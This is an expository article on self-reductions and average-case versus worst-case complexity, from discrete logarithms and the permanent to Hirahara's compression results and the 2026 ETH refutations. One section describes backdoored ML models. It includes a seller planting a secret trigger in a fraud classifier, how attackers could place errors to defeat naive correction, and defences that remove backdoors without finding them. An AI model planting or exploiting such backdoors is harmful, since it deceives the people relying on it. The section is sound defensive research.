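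The limit disappears if one can check an answer. The discrete logarithm problem is to find x from h = gˣ modulo a large prime. One can multiply h by gʳ for a random r, run the solver on the product, subtract r from its output, and check that g raised to the result equals h. Even if the solver is right on only 1% of inputs, 500 attempts, each with a new random r, all fail with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) lists this problem among those with known worst-case to average-case reductions, along with the permanent and certain lattice problems.

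For linear problems, recent work also needs only very low accuracy from the original algorithm. *Optimal Random Self-Reductions for All Linear Problems* covers multiplying a fixed matrix by a given vector over a finite field. A linear-size circuit that is right on any constant share of inputs, such as 1%, can be used to build a randomised linear-size circuit that is right on every input with high probability. Hirahara and Shimizu (2025) have a similar result for multiplying two matrices modulo a prime. Modulo 101, guessing gets about 1% of the entries right, and an efficient algorithm that gets an average of 2% right on random matrices can be turned into one that works for every pair.

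### The permanent of a 100 × 100 matrix

The permanent takes more queries. For an n × n matrix, it is the sum of all products of n entries with one from each row and column. Let A be an n × n matrix with entries modulo a prime M, and let R be a random matrix of the same kind. For each t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, A + tR looks random. Its entries are linear in t, so its permanent is a polynomial in t of degree at most n. Any n + 1 values determine this polynomial, including its value at t = 0, which is the permanent of A.

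For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), so its permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. With M = 11 and an R whose rows are (1, 0) and (2, 1), the permanents at t = 1, 2 and 3 are 9, 10 and 2 modulo 11. A polynomial of degree 2 satisfies

value at 0 = 3 × (value at 1) − 3 × (value at 2) + (value at 3)

This gives 27 − 30 + 2 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11.

A 100 × 100 matrix needs 101 queries per attempt, so p has to be below 1/202, or about 0.5%. If p is 0.1%, each attempt fails at most 10.1% of the time, and the majority answer of 15 attempts, which take 1,515 queries, is wrong less than once in 20,000 times. If p is 1%, the bound on each attempt's failure rate is 101%, which guarantees nothing.

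Extra queries let the method tolerate many more wrong replies. Two different polynomials of degree at most 100 can agree at no more than 100 values of t. If 50 of 201 replies are wrong, the right polynomial matches the other 151, while any other polynomial matches at most 150 (100 of the correct replies and all 50 wrong ones). The right polynomial is therefore the best match, and the decoding methods that correct errors caused by scratches on compact discs can find it quickly.

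In general, m replies can absorb e = (m − 101)/2 wrong ones. On average at most pm replies are wrong, so the chance of more than e wrong replies is at most pm/(e + 1). Keeping this below ½ gives the following limits:

| Queries per attempt | Wrong replies absorbed | p must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 201 | 50 | 12.7% |
| 1,001 | 450 | 22.5% |
| 10,001 | 4,950 | 24.8% |

Doubling the number of queries raises the permitted error 25-fold. The permitted error also no longer depends on the size of the matrix, since about 2n queries are enough for a p of 12% at any n. Rutgers University's *Complexity of Computation Lecture 10* (2007) gives a result of this kind: a program that computes the permanent on slightly more than 7/8 of inputs can be turned into one that computes it on all inputs. Choosing the queries along a curve, A + tR + t²S with a second random matrix S, makes any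 two of them independent and raises the permitted error to just under one half.

The program has to be accurate on matrices whose entries are random numbers from 0 to M − 1. Accuracy on random matrices of 0s and 1s would not help, because the procedure almost never runs the program on those.

### Repairing a network without finding the fault

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies self-correction to neural networks with *backdoors*, hidden flaws that an attacker can trigger. In the paper's example, a tax authority buys a model that is 90% accurate at spotting fraudulent returns. The seller has built it so that a small, secret change to any return, such as a different way of writing the address, makes the model approve it. Earlier work showed that some backdoors can't be detected without breaking standard cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues'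 approach aims to remove backdoors without detecting them, much as washing one's hands removes germs that nobody can see.

It matters where the wrong answers fall. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts modulo n but is wrong on a randomly chosen 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, one picks a random u, runs P to get x + u and y − u, and then runs P again to add the two results. All three results are right about 61% of the time, so for large n the majority answer from 501 attempts is wrong less than once in a million.

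An attacker could defeat this scheme with far fewer errors, only one in n of all additions. The last call always adds two numbers whose sum is x + y, so corrupting every pair that adds up to 70 ruins every attempt at 40 + 30. A safer procedure picks random u and v, uses P to compute (x + u) + (y + v) and u + v, then subtracts the second result from the first without using P. *Recovery Reductions, Conjectures, and Barriers* (2025) studies the easier case of randomly placed errors, but defending against a deliberate backdoor requires a method that works wherever the errors are.

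Inputs to networks are usually not numbers modulo n, so adding a random shift may produce something that looks nothing like a normal input. Goldwasser and colleagues query the model at points that each follow the ordinary distribution of inputs but are correlated with one another. A mirror image shows how this is possible for normally distributed inputs and a true label that is a linear function f of 100 features. To find f(x), choose a random input y, and let z be its reflection in the plane through the origin at right angles to x. Both y and z look like ordinary inputs, and y − z points along x, so

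f(x) = |x|² × (f(y) − f(z)) / (2 x·y)

where |x| is the length of x and x·y is the sum of the products of matching features. The model's own answer about x plays no part. If the backdoor affects 1% of ordinary inputs, an attempt goes badly wrong at most 2% of the time, and the median of a few dozen attempts removes its influence.

Besides requiring extra calls, the method amplifies small errors in uncorrupted replies. The formula typically multiplies the difference between the replies by about seven, so two replies that are each off by 0.01 can put the result off by about 0.15. Averaging many attempts would reduce this noise, but a single corrupted reply can ruin an average. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore split the attempts into batches, take the median of each batch, and average the medians. The more common method, which averages each batch and then takes the median of the averages,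 would fail here. With 50 attempts per batch and 2% of attempts corrupted, about 64% of batches contain at least one bad value, which can spoil the batch's average but hardly moves its median.

If the true label is a polynomial of degree d, each attempt needs about d + 1 queries along a line, as with the permanent. For degree 9 that is ten queries, so without decoding, p must be below 5%. Correcting one answer with 15 attempts then takes 150 calls.

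Goldwasser and colleagues also have a *global* method, which produces a whole clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. It applies when the labels are close to a *Fourier-heavy* function of a string of bits. Any yes-or-no function of bits is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether an odd number of bits in a chosen set are 1. In a Fourier-heavy function, the parities that matter have a noticeable weight. The method finds those parities and rebuilds the function from them.

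For instance, if a decision tree checks at most three bits of any input and its "yes" and "no" answers count as +1 and −1, every weight is a multiple of 1/8. Each weight is an average over all inputs, so changing the answers on 3% of inputs moves it by at most 0.06. That is less than half of 1/8, so rounding each weight to the nearest multiple restores its true value and removes the backdoor.

None of this requires access to the model's weights or trust in its developer, but it does require strong assumptions about the true labels. It seems unlikely, for example, that a low-degree polynomial or a shallow decision tree over the words of an answer could closely approximate whether the answer would help someone build a weapon. If the true labels were that simple, one could also learn them directly from data, so this method is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model.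 Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real systems.

The corrected model also keeps its ordinary mistakes. The security definition requires its answers to be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, but it doesn't require every answer to be true.

A more familiar defence, *randomised smoothing*, also wraps a model in extra queries, but it queries the model on slightly altered versions of x. An attacker who wants a wrong answer at x can corrupt the model's answers on all of those versions without noticeably lowering its average accuracy. ARC's Paul Christiano and Jacob Hilton, with two colleagues, studied backdoors under the opposite assumptions, where the attacker chooses the true function, but the input to classify is random and the defender can read the model's code.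 They found that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

People have mostly found self-reductions by hand. Paper Notes' *Learning Randomized Reductions* describes a system that uses a language model to search for them. The system raised coverage of a set of 80 functions from 54% to 80%, and found the first known self-reduction for the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function.

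### Why the method stops short of NP-complete problems

Self-correction deals with p, the error over inputs to one function. Treating ε the same way would mean judging a particular network by running a verifier on many random ones. This cannot work for ARC's verifier unless NP = coNP. If the no-coincidence conjecture is false, there is no V to extend. If it is true, an efficient way to extend V from 99% of circuits to all of them would produce the perfect verifier that the barrier rules out.

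A related limit applies to algorithms that work without explanations. Feigenbaum and Fortnow showed that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no NP-complete problem has a self-reduction like those above that is *non-adaptive*, meaning that it chooses all its queries before seeing any reply.

The argument turns the self-reduction into short proofs that a formula has no solution. Suppose a self-reduction for 3SAT makes three queries, each about a formula that looks random, and 30% of random formulas have a solution. A verifier runs the self-reduction 1,000 times on the original formula, and a prover supplies solutions to as many of the resulting 3,000 formulas as possible.

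For each of the three questions, about 300 of the 1,000 formulas should have solutions, and the number will rarely fall below 250 or rise above 350. The verifier therefore requires at least 250 solutions per question. The prover cannot invent a solution to a formula that has none, so it can cheat only by withholding solutions that exist. It can withhold at most about 100 per question, which spoils at most about 300 of the 1,000 runs, so the majority still gives the right answer.

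The list of solutions is then a short proof that the original formula has no solution. The verifier needs to know the 30% figure for each formula length, which it can receive as advice. coNP would therefore lie in NP/poly, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

Bogdanov and Trevisan extended this to non-adaptive black-box methods whose queries may have any distribution. The result doesn't cover the permanent, because the solver's reply is a number with no known short proof for the prover to supply. It doesn't cover the discrete logarithm either, because both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs. Claims that no input makes a network misbehave are coNP-complete, so neither exception applies to them.

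Two approaches remain open. One is adaptive, meaning it chooses later queries based on earlier replies, and the other uses information about the solver beyond its replies. *Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions* (Hirahara, 2021) states that no known adaptive method gets past the barrier.

### Hirahara's reductions

Hirahara shows that if every NP problem has an errorless algorithm that is fast on average, for every distribution that an efficient program can sample, then every problem in UP has an algorithm that solves *every* n-bit instance in time 2^(O(n/log n)). UP is the class of NP problems in which each "yes" instance has exactly one certificate. The same result holds for all of NP if one can also quickly predict how long the average-case algorithms will take on each instance.

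The proof measures how far an instance x can be compressed by the length of the shortest program that prints it within a time limit. Suppose x is 1,000 bits long, and the limit starts at 1,000 steps and is squared five times, ending at 10⁹⁶ steps. The shortest program cannot get longer as the limit rises, and its length stays between zero and about 1,000 bits, so at least one of the five squarings must shorten it by no more than 200 bits.

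Roughly speaking, Hirahara shows that a program no longer than this shrinkage can turn x into its certificate. The algorithm tries all 2²⁰⁰ programs of that length. Even if each ran for 10⁹⁶ steps, the total would be about 10¹⁵⁶, compared with 10³⁰¹ candidates for a 1,000-bit certificate. For larger n, the number of squarings can grow in proportion to log n, which is where the exponent n/log n comes from. (The example ignores constant factors, which the theorem leaves open.)

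This gets past the barrier because it depends on the solver being fast. The construction applies the assumed algorithm to itself repeatedly, and each round raises the running time to a higher power. A black-box method has to work with any accurate solver, however slow, and a slow one would make these running times enormous.

The solver also has to be errorless, because the proof needs a way to recognise compressible strings. Fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits, so an error-prone algorithm could call every string incompressible and almost always be right, like the algorithm that always answers "no such group" about mutual friends. An errorless algorithm never calls a compressible string incompressible, though it may answer "don't know". A test that treats each "don't know" as "possibly compressible" therefore accepts every compressible string and rejects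 nearly all random ones. Without further assumptions, nobody has a comparable reduction for algorithms that give unmarked wrong answers. This is another reason to prefer an errorless standard where one is practical.

Even so, 2^(O(n/log n)) is far from polynomial time. The newest work shows what would be needed to close the gap for the whole polynomial hierarchy, a necessary step towards closing it for NP. Hirahara (2020) showed that every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average exactly when a certain compression problem is easy in every case. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves a randomised version of this result and a matching statement for worst-case easiness.

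The task in both compression problems is to decide whether some short program prints a given string within t steps, and either answer is allowed in borderline cases. The problems differ in how much extra time a clear "no" must rule out. In the coarse problem, which corresponds to average-case easiness, a clear "no" means that no short program succeeds even with a polynomially larger limit, such as t². In the fine problem, which corresponds to worst-case easiness, the limit is only slightly larger, such as t + n². With t = 1 million and n = 1,000, these limits are a trillion steps and two million steps. Showing that an efficient algorithm for the coarse problem yields one for the fine problem would therefore prove that a hierarchy that is easy on average is easy in every case.

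Goldberg and colleagues also show that one broad class of standard arguments cannot prove this, namely those that would still hold if every algorithm had access to the same outside source of answers. They treated the question as open on 15 October 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists OpenAI's results in theoretical computer science from that month, has no title suggesting that OpenAI had settled it for NP.

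### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A reduction turns one algorithm into another and needs no assumption about which problems are hard. Many papers combine a reduction with such an assumption to conclude that a problem is hard on average. The October 2026 refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) affect only these conclusions.

Hirahara's theorem shows that NP is hard on average in the sense above if some NP problem takes longer than 2^(O(n/log n)), where n is the number of bits in the instance. 3SAT cannot be that problem because exhaustive search already solves it within that time, so a faster 3SAT algorithm does not affect the assumption. For example, a formula with 1,000 variables and 1,000 clauses takes about 33,000 bits to write down, which makes 2^(n/log n) about 2²²⁰⁰, while there are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments to try.

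Hirahara's candidate is the problem of deciding whether a circuit of a given size and type can compute a function, given a full table of the function's outputs. In 2021, no known algorithm solved this in 2^(o(N)) steps on a table of N bits. The new algorithms don't obviously help. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that they give nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3SAT adds too many variables. A subexponential algorithm for every NP problem would require solving 3SAT in time 2^(n^(o(1))), which is much faster than OpenAI achieved.

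The hardness result for counting bicliques did lose its support. A biclique is a group of *a* users and *b* films in which every user has seen every film. *Nearly Optimal Average-Case Complexity of Counting Bicliques Under SETH* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2020) assumed SETH, a strong form of ETH, and concluded that for suitable *b* no algorithm much faster than nᵃ steps can count bicliques correctly on nearly all random graphs with about n vertices on each side. That conclusion may still be true, but the paper no longer supports it, because SETH was refuted along with ETH. This holds even though the new algorithms save no time on any formula small enough to write down.

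The reduction still holds. If an algorithm counts bicliques correctly on all but a 1/polylog(n) share of random graphs, another algorithm can count them correctly on every graph, with probability at least 2/3, taking only polylog(n) times as long. Here polylog(n) means a fixed power of log n. Counting bicliques in random graphs is therefore almost as hard as counting them in the worst graphs, however hard that turns out to be.

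The evidence that the permanent is hard to compute has grown stronger. The November 2026 proofs that VP and VNP differ imply that no polynomial-size circuit built only from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent over ordinary numbers. The proofs don't rule out a fast algorithm that works directly on the bits. If such an algorithm were right on even 90% of random matrices modulo each suitable prime, the decoding method above would make it right on all of them.
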